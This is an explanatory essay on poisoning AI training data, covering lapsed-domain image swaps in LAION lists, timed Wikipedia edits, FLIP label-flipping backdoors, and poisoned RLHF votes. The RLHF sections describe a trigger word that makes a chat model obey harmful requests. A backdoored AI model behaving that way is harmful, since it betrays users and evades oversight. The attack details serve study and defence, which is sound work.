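Many public image collections consist of little more than web addresses. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022 as huge tables without the images themselves. Each row gives the web address of an image, a caption and a few measurements. To train on either collection, a user runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever it serves that day.

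In such a collection, the images are the raw data and the addresses are metadata. The captions serve as labels, because models trained on these collections learn to match pictures with text. LAION controls the addresses and captions but not the images, which stay on millions of websites whose owners may change or delete them or let the site lapse.

### Why LAION released addresses

LAION's software searched the web pages archived by Common Crawl for images with alt text, a short description that a website's author adds for people who can't see the picture. It downloaded each image and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that makes comparable embeddings of pictures and text, to check whether the picture matched the description. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) dropped every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point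 in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For the larger collection, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. This filtering reduced about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, after which LAION discarded the images.

According to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, publishers list addresses instead of distributing images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images behind LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. LAION stresses the legal side. Its *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet", so a photographer who wants a picture removed has to ask the website that hosts it. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues present this as consent that people can withdraw. Once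 the host deletes a photo, it also disappears from the collection, because later users find nothing at its address.

If deleting a picture at its address changes the collection, so does replacing it. The person who controls an address today may not be the person who controlled it when LAION visited.

### Buying lapsed domains

People lease web domains, and if the holder stops renewing one, anyone can register it. The collection still lists addresses on that domain, so the new holder decides what later users download from them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different things at the same address.

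The attacker can read the entire list but can't add rows or rewrite captions. He can change only the images hosted on domains he controls, and the changes affect only people who download the images after he takes over those domains.

To measure how much of each collection was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten collections in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was selling the name, and ranked the domains by the number of images a buyer would get per dollar. Six of the collections show the pattern.

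| Collection | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (celebrity faces) | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

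Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. The cost is yearly because the attacker has to keep leasing the domains until victims download the images.

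Whether there were still victims to reach was a fair question, since many laboratories downloaded their copies years ago. The team bought six expired domains from each collection and logged who asked for the missing pictures. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled, from all six domains, and made at least half of its requests for that collection's pictures. This is a strict test. For Conceptual Captions 3M it cut 2,401 visitors a month to 64. Even so, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. (They poisoned none. Their server answered every request with "not found".)

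#### What swapped images do to a model

An attacker who can't write captions has to choose among those already on the list. Suppose he wants a model to classify a photo of a particular dog as an apple. He looks for rows whose captions mention apples and whose domains are for sale, buys those domains, and puts the dog photo at the listed addresses. A model trained on the resulting data is repeatedly given the dog photo with the word "apple".

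Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only rows they could have bought for $1,000. They swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of trials. A second version made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, treat a chosen image as pornographic more than 90% of the time.

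The team also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. For LAION-400M they could only compare embeddings, since nobody had kept the original files. By August 2022, 183 million images had an embedding that differed measurably from the one computed at release. The team inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. With so many innocent changes, though, a careful attacker who changed only a few hundred images would be hard to spot.

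### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia, by contrast, forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and publishes complete copies of its text, called snapshots, for download. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will copy a page can edit it just beforehand. The edit then stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

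The timing was easy to predict. When they studied it, the program copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed. Write t₀ for the time when the present snapshot starts and tᵢ for the time when the program reaches article i, with a prime for the same times in the previous snapshot. Then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

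If the program reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it should reach it about nine hours into this one. Wikipedia doesn't publish the earlier copying time tᵢ′, but the article's edit history shows that it falls after the last edit included in the snapshot and before the first one left out. Applying the same reasoning to neighbouring articles narrows the interval further. The researchers' estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes.

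An attacker's edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. The share of edits that succeed is therefore the average, over all articles, of

(1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance that someone has already undone it)

The team derived the second factor from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, in which about 32% of corrections took more than an hour. With the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would have entered the snapshot. They ran the same analysis on 35 other language editions and found 22 easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the moment of copying is easier to predict.

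The researchers calculated the 6.5% figure without editing any articles. They were cautious in using the worst end of every time interval for the attacker and allowing only one attempt per article. But the figure greatly overstates how many articles an attacker could alter, because Wikipedia would block the accounts of anyone trying to edit millions of articles in a day, as the researchers acknowledge. It is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through.

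Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, a malicious edit is live for about a tenth of that time, so roughly 90% of the attacked articles would be copied without it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The share of bad edits caught would rise from 50% after five minutes to 90% after a day. Neither measure helps much with an article that no one checks for weeks.

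### Checksums and harmless changes

To guard against swapped images, Carlini and colleagues ask publishers to list a cryptographic hash of each file alongside its address. This is a checksum of the file's contents, designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same checksum. They recommend SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash.

Suppose the file at some address contains only the word *hello*. Its SHA-256 code is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba, and the publisher writes it in the row. A year later, a user's program fetches the file and computes the code again. If the file still contains *hello*, the codes match and the program keeps it. If it now contains *Hello*, the new code begins 185f8db3 and looks nothing like the recorded one, so the program discards the file, whether or not the change was malicious.

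The main objection to checking images against a hash is that a hash doesn't show whether a change matters. If a website resizes a photo or saves it in another format, the photo looks the same to a viewer, but its hash changes completely. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the collection again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who insisted on a match would be safe from swapped images but would lose two thirds of the collection.

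A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when an image is resized or compressed. COYO-700M has included perceptual hashes since its release. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check works well for recognising harmless changes but does little to stop a deliberate attack.

Hashes can reveal a changed image only if they are computed from the image and someone checks them. Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, one release of LAION-5B had hashes of the text of each address and caption. Those hashes could reveal a changed address or caption, but not a changed image. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes of the images, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one verified them.

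After the disclosure, six of the collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, began to include image hashes. The team also built a hash check into img2dataset, LAION's own download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the traffic on the team's domains. The check is off by default. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

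LAION (2024) dates its hashes to March 2023, more than a year after it began collecting LAION-5B. It had not kept the original images, so the hashes presumably record what the addresses served at that later date. If an attacker had swapped an image before then, the hash would match the swapped version.

### Dead links

A dead link is a loss of availability. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead. For DataComp-1B, a later list of the same type, *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports 1.12 billion working addresses out of 1.39 billion, so about 19% no longer worked. The most recent figure comes from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), whose crawler had tried 372 million DataComp addresses by April 2026 and obtained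 a file from 76.1% of them. These studies used different selections of addresses, so they don't give a precise rate of loss, but it seems safe to expect a list to lose a fifth or more of its images within a few years.

Collections that combine several images in one document lose more data, because one missing image can make the whole document unusable. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) discarded any document in OBELICS, a collection of web pages with their pictures, if a single image was missing. By June 2024, only half of the 141 million documents remained.

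Text collections published as lists of web addresses have the same problem. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which presents a dataset of German academic web pages, tested its own list in August 2026 and found that 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF files could still be downloaded. Just over half of the downloaded PDFs were identical to the archived files, so a strict hash check would have kept 23% of all the PDFs on the list.

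A developer with billions of images can usually do without a fifth of them. Missing or changed images do more harm to science and auditing. Two laboratories that train on "LAION-5B" in different years train on different pictures, and neither can reconstruct what the other used. Outsiders can't tell from the list whether Stable Diffusion trained on a certain photo, because the address may have been dead or served something else on the day of the download.

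The missing images also differ a little from the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a DataComp collection, compared random samples of working and failed links. The missing images were on average slightly larger, showed slightly more faces and matched their captions slightly better. Links whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or social security numbers were slightly more likely than average to be dead. The list still contained those captions, so personal details in a caption remain there after the image is withdrawn.

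If a link stopped working because its domain registration lapsed, anyone who buys the domain can serve a poisoned image at the same address. A user who later retries failed downloads gives that buyer another chance to get the image into the user's copy of the dataset.

Publishers can solve both problems by storing the images themselves, if they have the right to. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) uses only images that are free of copyright, keeps its own copies, and replaces any image that has to be withdrawn with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. Museums and libraries also don't have to serve the same files to every laboratory that uses the collection. However, this approach limits the collection's size, and 12 million images are only about 0.2% of the number in LAION-5B.

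### The illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that web addresses in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. samleecole's summary of the article, posted on the news site Slashdot, describes the detection method as a combination of cryptographic and perceptual hash matching.

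LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before release, and the metadata included a score from 0 to 1 for how likely each image was to be pornographic. LAION's policy was to tag offensive material and let users decide whether to exclude it. According to LAION, the overwhelming majority of the illegal images it later identified scored above 0.99.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and reissued it on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION had discarded the pictures, but it had kept the hashes it computed in March 2023 to guard against poisoning. By comparing the two sets, it found 2,236 rows to delete, including Thiel's 1,008, without anyone at LAION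 having to open a link.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. It says the result refutes claims of many thousands. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes from Thiel matched anything in LAION's records. LAION doesn't explain the other 1,400, but exact hashes miss any image that a website had re-encoded between downloads and any illegal image that the organisations hadn't yet catalogued.

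If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone with the old list could have found them by comparing it with the corrected one. LAION therefore also deleted about 65 million rows that combined a high pornography score with suspicious keywords, so the illegal links make up roughly one in 29,000 of the differences. People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry absent from the new list, without learning which entries were illegal.

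LAION also removed links to private photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, which Human Rights Watch (2024) had traced through the dataset. The photos were not illegal, but the children's families had not agreed to their use in the dataset.

#### Why the old copies stayed out

LAION could ask people to delete the earlier list but could not make them. It acknowledges that past releases still circulate through torrents, which share files directly between users' computers. Many users had also downloaded the listed images to their own disks, where neither LAION nor the original websites can delete them. Thiel told 404 Media, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they took "extraordinary measures to stop it".

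LAION's argument that deleting a picture at its source removes it from the dataset is therefore true only for future downloads. Publishing addresses gave LAION little control over existing copies and none over the models trained on them.

### Missing licences and sources

Image collections published as lists of web addresses have weak records of where each image came from and of its licence, which should show whether a user may train on it. The rows of LAION-400M have a field for a Creative Commons licence, a standard form of permission to reuse a work, but only "if applicable". The description of LAION-5B does not mention a licence field.

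The licence on a LAION dataset can cover only the list of web addresses, since LAION doesn't own the pictures. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes LAION's datasets as released under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. In *Suggestion*, adamhrv, a user of the hosting site Hugging Face, complained that a page there gave the licence as CC-BY-4.0. Re-LAION-5B uses Apache 2.0. Later work can easily lose the distinction between the list and the pictures. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* gives an MIT licence for its DataComp images and states that its filtered selection inherits the original licences of the datasets.

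*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the collection process keeps the address of the image file but not the address of the page where the image appeared. The two are often on different sites. For example, a photographer may state on her own page that nobody may train AI on her work, while a separate hosting service stores the file. The list then records only the hosting service. The missing page address also makes poisoning harder to clean up, because a developer who learns that a certain site published misleading captions can't find that site's images in the list.

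The problem also affects text datasets. In 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 of them for the Data Provenance Initiative. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The joint guidance that NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 takes both attacks and most of the remedies from Carlini and colleagues. It treats the attacks as viable for people with few resources. The guidance is not binding, but it is stricter than current practice in several ways.

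For lists such as LAION's, NSA recommends that publishers hash every item and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. It also recommends that publishers periodically download the items again and remove or review any that have changed. This is sensible for a small collection, but a volunteer organisation could hardly review the 183 million changed images in LAION-400M, and removing them all would shrink the collection by nearly half. For snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, the guidance recommends random order or a delay for review, and tells users to take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. For text or images straight from a crawl, where no trusted original exists, it suggests accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An organisation that can't check its data properly should not use a web crawl.

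Whoever receives a dataset should sign it on arrival and record its origin and every later change in an append-only ledger. If the signature fails verification just before training, the NSA advises stopping to audit the whole database. The signature should also cover any loading instructions that come with the data, since a computer may run them as code. The guidance also recommends that organisations check before training that metadata is complete and consistent, and fill any gaps from trusted outside sources.

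These measures catch different failures.

| Failure | Hash check at download | Signature on the list or snapshot | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger buys a domain and swaps its images | Catches it if the hash is older than the swap | Misses it, because the list is unchanged | Helps to find the domain's other images |
| Someone circulates an altered list | Misses it if he replaces the hashes too | Catches it | Shows which version came first |
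| A malicious edit enters a Wikipedia snapshot | Misses it, because the snapshot really contains the edit | Misses it for the same reason | Identifies the edit for later removal |
| An image disappears | Can't restore it | Can't restore it | Shows what is missing |
| An illegal image is in the original crawl | Misses it, unless someone compares the hashes with lists of known images | Misses it | Helps to trace copies |
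| The licence is missing or wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the record includes the source page and its terms |

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, meaning attacks that manipulate the training data. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

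Article 15 puts the duty on the company that provides the high-risk system, so it would not have required LAION to publish hashes. A company that trained such a system on an address list would have to deal with lapsed domains and timed edits. Checking hashes is an obvious way to deal with lapsed domains, though the Article does not prescribe a technique. Its rule on poisoning would not have covered the dead links, the wrong licences or the abuse images, because nobody had manipulated the training data to cause them.

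## Changed labels on untouched data

If somebody changes an image's label, a model trained on it can learn something false even though the image still matches its recorded hash. Researchers call this label flipping.

Suppose the bank's software gives every e-mail an alarm score, and clerks have labelled five e-mails as routine and five as urgent. The routine ones score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the urgent ones score 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. A simple classifier averages the scores in each class and puts a new e-mail in the class whose average is nearer to its score. The averages are 3 and 9, so the boundary lies at 6, and an e-mail with a score of 7 counts as urgent.

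A dishonest clerk now marks the e-mails that scored 7 and 8 as routine. The averages become 4.3 and 10, the boundary moves to 7.1, and a new e-mail with a score of 7 counts as routine. If he had picked the e-mails that scored 10 and 11 instead, the boundary would have moved only to 6.6, and the new e-mail would still count as urgent. The damage depends on which labels he flips as well as on how many.

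The bank would probably notice this attack, because its classifier now gets ordinary e-mails wrong. A backdoor is harder to notice, but it used to require more access. In a typical "dirty-label" attack, as Fendley and colleagues use the term, the attacker puts a trigger into some training items and gives them the wrong label. An annotator who receives images and returns only labels cannot insert the trigger.

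### A backdoor built from labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an annotator can plant a backdoor in a model by changing only the training labels. The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. The attack was meant to make a model classify a truck as a deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the picture, although no training photo contained the pattern.

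In the FLIP attack, the attacker first trains a model, called the expert, on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, which includes truck photos with the pattern and the label "deer". He saves the expert's weights at many points during training. The victim never receives the expert or the altered photos.

The attacker then looks for labels that would lead a model along the same path using only clean photos. Starting from saved weights θₖ, he computes two alternative training steps. One uses a batch with poisoned photos and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses clean versions of the same photos, with labels that he can adjust, and leads to φₖ₊₁. He adjusts the labels to reduce

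‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² ÷ ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two results, relative to the squared length of the expert's step. If it reached zero at every step, training on clean photos would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly.

At this stage each photo has a score for every class, but an annotator must assign it a single class. The attacker therefore ranks the photos by how far the score of the highest-scoring wrong class exceeds that of the correct class, then flips the labels of the highest-ranked photos.

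This works because a training step depends on images and labels together. A batch of ordinary truck photos with carefully chosen wrong labels can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of truck photos with the pattern. The attack's efficiency depends mostly on which photos are relabelled. When Jha and colleagues relabelled random trucks as deer, they needed to change roughly ten times as many labels.

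The table gives their results for ResNet-32, a small image classifier, averaged over ten runs. Among truck photos with the pattern, attack success is the share that the model classified as deer.

| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% |
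| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% |

With 2% of the labels flipped, the attack almost always succeeded and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points (1.8 in the abstract), to 90.68%. A developer who had never trained on the clean labels would have no reason to find that accuracy suspicious.

Flipping 1,500 labels achieved a success rate of only 29.9% when the trigger was three altered pixels. The attacker also needs the training photos, and the attack weakens if he has only some of them. Knowing the victim's model matters less. Labels designed for ResNet-32 still achieved 98% on the larger ResNet-18, though only 40% when the victim adapted the last layer of a big pre-trained model. As with other backdoors, the attacker must also be able to put the trigger on the pictures the finished model classifies.

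Such labels can come from a model as well as from a hostile annotator. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, so the teacher's outputs serve as labels. Developers had regarded this as a defence against backdoors, and when the teacher had a conventional backdoor, the attack succeeded on the student only 0.2% of the time. Jha and colleagues built a version of FLIP for distillation that reliably transferred the backdoor to the student.

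### Finding the flipped labels

Inspecting the images alone does not reveal the attack, because each is exactly as the developer collected it. Detecting the attack requires comparing each image with its label.

A person can easily make that comparison for trucks and deer. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced FLIP with 1,500 flips, of which 1,297 fell on trucks and 1,209 gave the label "deer". The 1,500 flips affected 3% of the dataset but about a quarter of the 5,000 trucks. A reviewer who looked through fifty photos labelled "deer" would find about ten that weren't deer, but would find only one or two errors in fifty photos sampled from the whole dataset, and might well put those down to annotator error. Checking each class is much harder with a thousand classes, or with medical scans that only a specialist can label.

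Automated checks often train a model on the suspect dataset and search its internal features for odd examples. Dey and Islam show that this works poorly because training has already adjusted those features to fit the false labels, so a photo of a dog labelled "cat" ends up among the cats. They tested a check that compares a photo's label with those of its nearest neighbours, and measured it by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On dogs relabelled as cats, the check scored 0.546 with the poisoned model's features and 0.967 with embeddings from DINOv2, a public image model that had never received the dataset's labels.

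Their most effective check compared each photo's DINOv2 embedding with the average embedding of every class. Deleting the 2,981 most suspicious photos (6%) and retraining cut the truck attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, an earlier defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, also brought it below 1%, but had to delete 10,000 photos. On dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time after the DINOv2 check and 51.3% after SPECTRE. Some dogs look enough like cats that the attacker can relabel them without making them stand out.

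An attacker who knows the check can also plan around it. When Dey and Islam restricted flips to photos that would score as unsuspicious, the class-average check found only 1.4% of them. But even with no defence, these flips appear to have succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with about 95% for the original attack on dogs. The simulated attacker chose only which labels to flip, so one who redesigned the whole attack around the check might do better.

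### From votes to a reward model

The labels that shape a chatbot are mostly votes. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these votes. It gives each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers predicts how people will vote:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

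Under the Bradley–Terry model, training reduces the error −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each vote, where r is the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal 2 points above a harmful answer. It then predicts that annotators will choose the refusal 88% of the time, and an honest vote for the refusal gives an error of 0.13. If somebody flips the vote, the error rises to 2.13, and training pushes the refusal's score down and the harmful answer's score up.

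The chat model then writes answers to many prompts, and developers adjust it towards answers with high reward. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. No person votes on these new answers, so any fault in the reward model directly affects the chat model's training.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested what a hostile annotator could do. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had voted for the more harmless of two answers. In some conversations, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the votes so that the harmful answer won. This goes slightly beyond changing labels, but in Anthropic's procedure the annotator also wrote the prompt, so one person controlled both. They wanted a chat model that obeyed any harmful request containing the trigger and otherwise behaved well.

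The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, lowered that figure to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger it was 74.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

The chat model was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 conversations, before the backdoor appeared in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic (murder) or if the chat model went through the prompts twice. In the final stage of training, the attacker's prompts are still used, but the attacker no longer labels the answers. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the corrupted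 reward model can reward it, and that happens too rarely when few prompts are poisoned. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree.

Rando and Tramèr call poisoning 5% of the data "likely impractical" for an attacker. That seems fair for a large workforce of paid annotators, but less so for a small specialist team. They also assume that the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. They think the share matters more than the number of poisoned examples because training for two passes with 3% of the data poisoned worked less well than training for one pass with 5%. But repeating the same prompts isn't the same as adding new ones, and they didn't vary the size of the dataset as Souly and colleagues did.

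Later work has asked how few votes an attacker could get away with. It often looks at direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs directly. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed a simplified DPO model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that flipping vote i changes the gradient, the correction that training applies to the weights, by a fixed vector vᵢ. The change is the same whatever the weights are at that moment. If g is the gradient that the honest votes would produce at the attacker's target weights, he needs a set of flips with

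Σ vᵢ = −g

so that training comes to rest at his target. No vᵢ is longer than 2β, where β is a DPO setting, so he needs at least ‖g‖ ÷ 2β flips. A target that honest votes strongly oppose therefore costs more.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the attacker to flip fewer labels. When a dataset has far more pairs than the reward model has features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, so the attacker can choose one that needs few changes. Both results come from simplified models in which the attacker has the whole dataset, and a lone annotator who sees only his own batch can't do these calculations.

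### Upvotes from the public

Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and periodically train on them. A user can't write the chatbot's answer, but can write a prompt that makes a certain answer likely and then upvote it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could train false information into a model. Their simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvoted the false one whenever it appeared.

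In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, on 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of which were hostile. They used KTO, a method that trains on single up or down votes. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about a "wag", an animal they had invented. It chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

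The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile votes all shift the model in the same direction, while honest votes about other subjects do little to counteract them. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining, where the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew.

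The effect was weaker on open questions. When asked what a wag was, the model mostly reverted to what it had learned earlier, and it gave the false answer only 16% of the time even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile. By contrast, after 200 hostile votes, 60% of the model's programs for a certain task skipped a standard security check. The model could presumably already produce the insecure pattern, so the votes only had to make it more common. With DPO in place of KTO, the false claim about the wag appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. These effects look a good deal weaker than those with KTO, though the paper calls them comparable.

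On this evidence, public votes work better for spreading bad habits than for planting facts. But the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and didn't filter feedback, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

### Honest mistakes and hostile flips

Many wrong labels don't come from attacks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. The FLIP attack needs to change only 2% of labels, so a developer can't recognise an attack from the overall error rate.

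Preference votes have no clear right answer, and honest disagreement is much more common than with labels that do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's annotators on 63% of pairs in the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels on 56%.

Honest mistakes do less damage per label than an attacker's changes because they aren't coordinated. Wu flipped votes at random and measured the average gap between the reward model's scores for the better and worse answers. Halving the gap took 16% flipped votes in a small model and 33% in a larger one, whereas an attacker with a trigger needed 0.5% to corrupt a reward model. Mistakes can still do serious harm if they follow a pattern. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs whose answers were closest in quality, the reward model lost almost all its signal,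 while flipping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. People are presumably most likely to make mistakes on the close pairs.

Software bugs can also create errors on a scale few attackers could match. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed which answer won in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading entries by hand, months after the dataset's release.

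Tools that find accidental label errors may miss deliberate ones. Confident Learning, the method that picked out suspicious labels in the ten test sets, did poorly against FLIP in Dey and Islam's experiments. It deleted as many photos as Dey and Islam's own check but left attack success at 51.3% on trucks and 67.3% on dogs. Its AUROC on dogs was slightly better than their check's, which is a good reason to judge a defence by how the retrained model behaves.

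### Checks on annotators

The simplest defence is to have several people vote on each item. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile, three randomly chosen annotators vote on each item, and two honest annotators disagree 37% of the time. Two or more of the three are hostile on only 0.7% of items. But on another 5% of items, a single hostile annotator breaks a tie between two honest ones. Hostile annotators therefore still decide about as many items as they would if each item had one annotator, although now only close ones, and Wu's results suggest that those matter most. The defence should work much better against a trigger, because honest annotators would see the odd word in the prompt, vote for the harmless answer anyway, and so teach the model to ignore the word. Anthropic used one annotator per item, which was cheaper and gave good results. Public upvotes usually have no second voter, because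 nobody else takes part in the conversation.

A developer can also look for annotators who disagree with the rest unusually often. This catches people who click at random, but it is weak against someone who votes honestly nine times in ten, because his agreement with others falls only from 63% to about 60%. The developer would need about 1,400 of his votes on items that others also labeled to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't due to chance.

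Experts can recheck a random sample of labels to get a good estimate of the general error rate. But if only 0.5% of votes are hostile, a sample of 200 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Asking the original annotators to confirm their votes is even less reliable. Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them it was their choice, and asked them to explain it. In 91% of 200 trials, the participants did not object. If a bug or an intruder swaps annotators' votes, the annotators may well defend the swapped version. Language models used as judges are not a safe substitute either. Most of the fifteen that Wu tested corrected a calm false claim about their choice, but the typical model gave in about 91% of the time when Wu explicitly pressured it to change a choice.

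Limiting each annotator's share of the votes prevents one person from doing much harm. If nobody may supply more than 0.1%, an attacker who needs 5% must control fifty accounts. That is hard in a company that checks its workers' identities but fairly easy on a public website. The cap also does little if an attack needs only a hundred votes.

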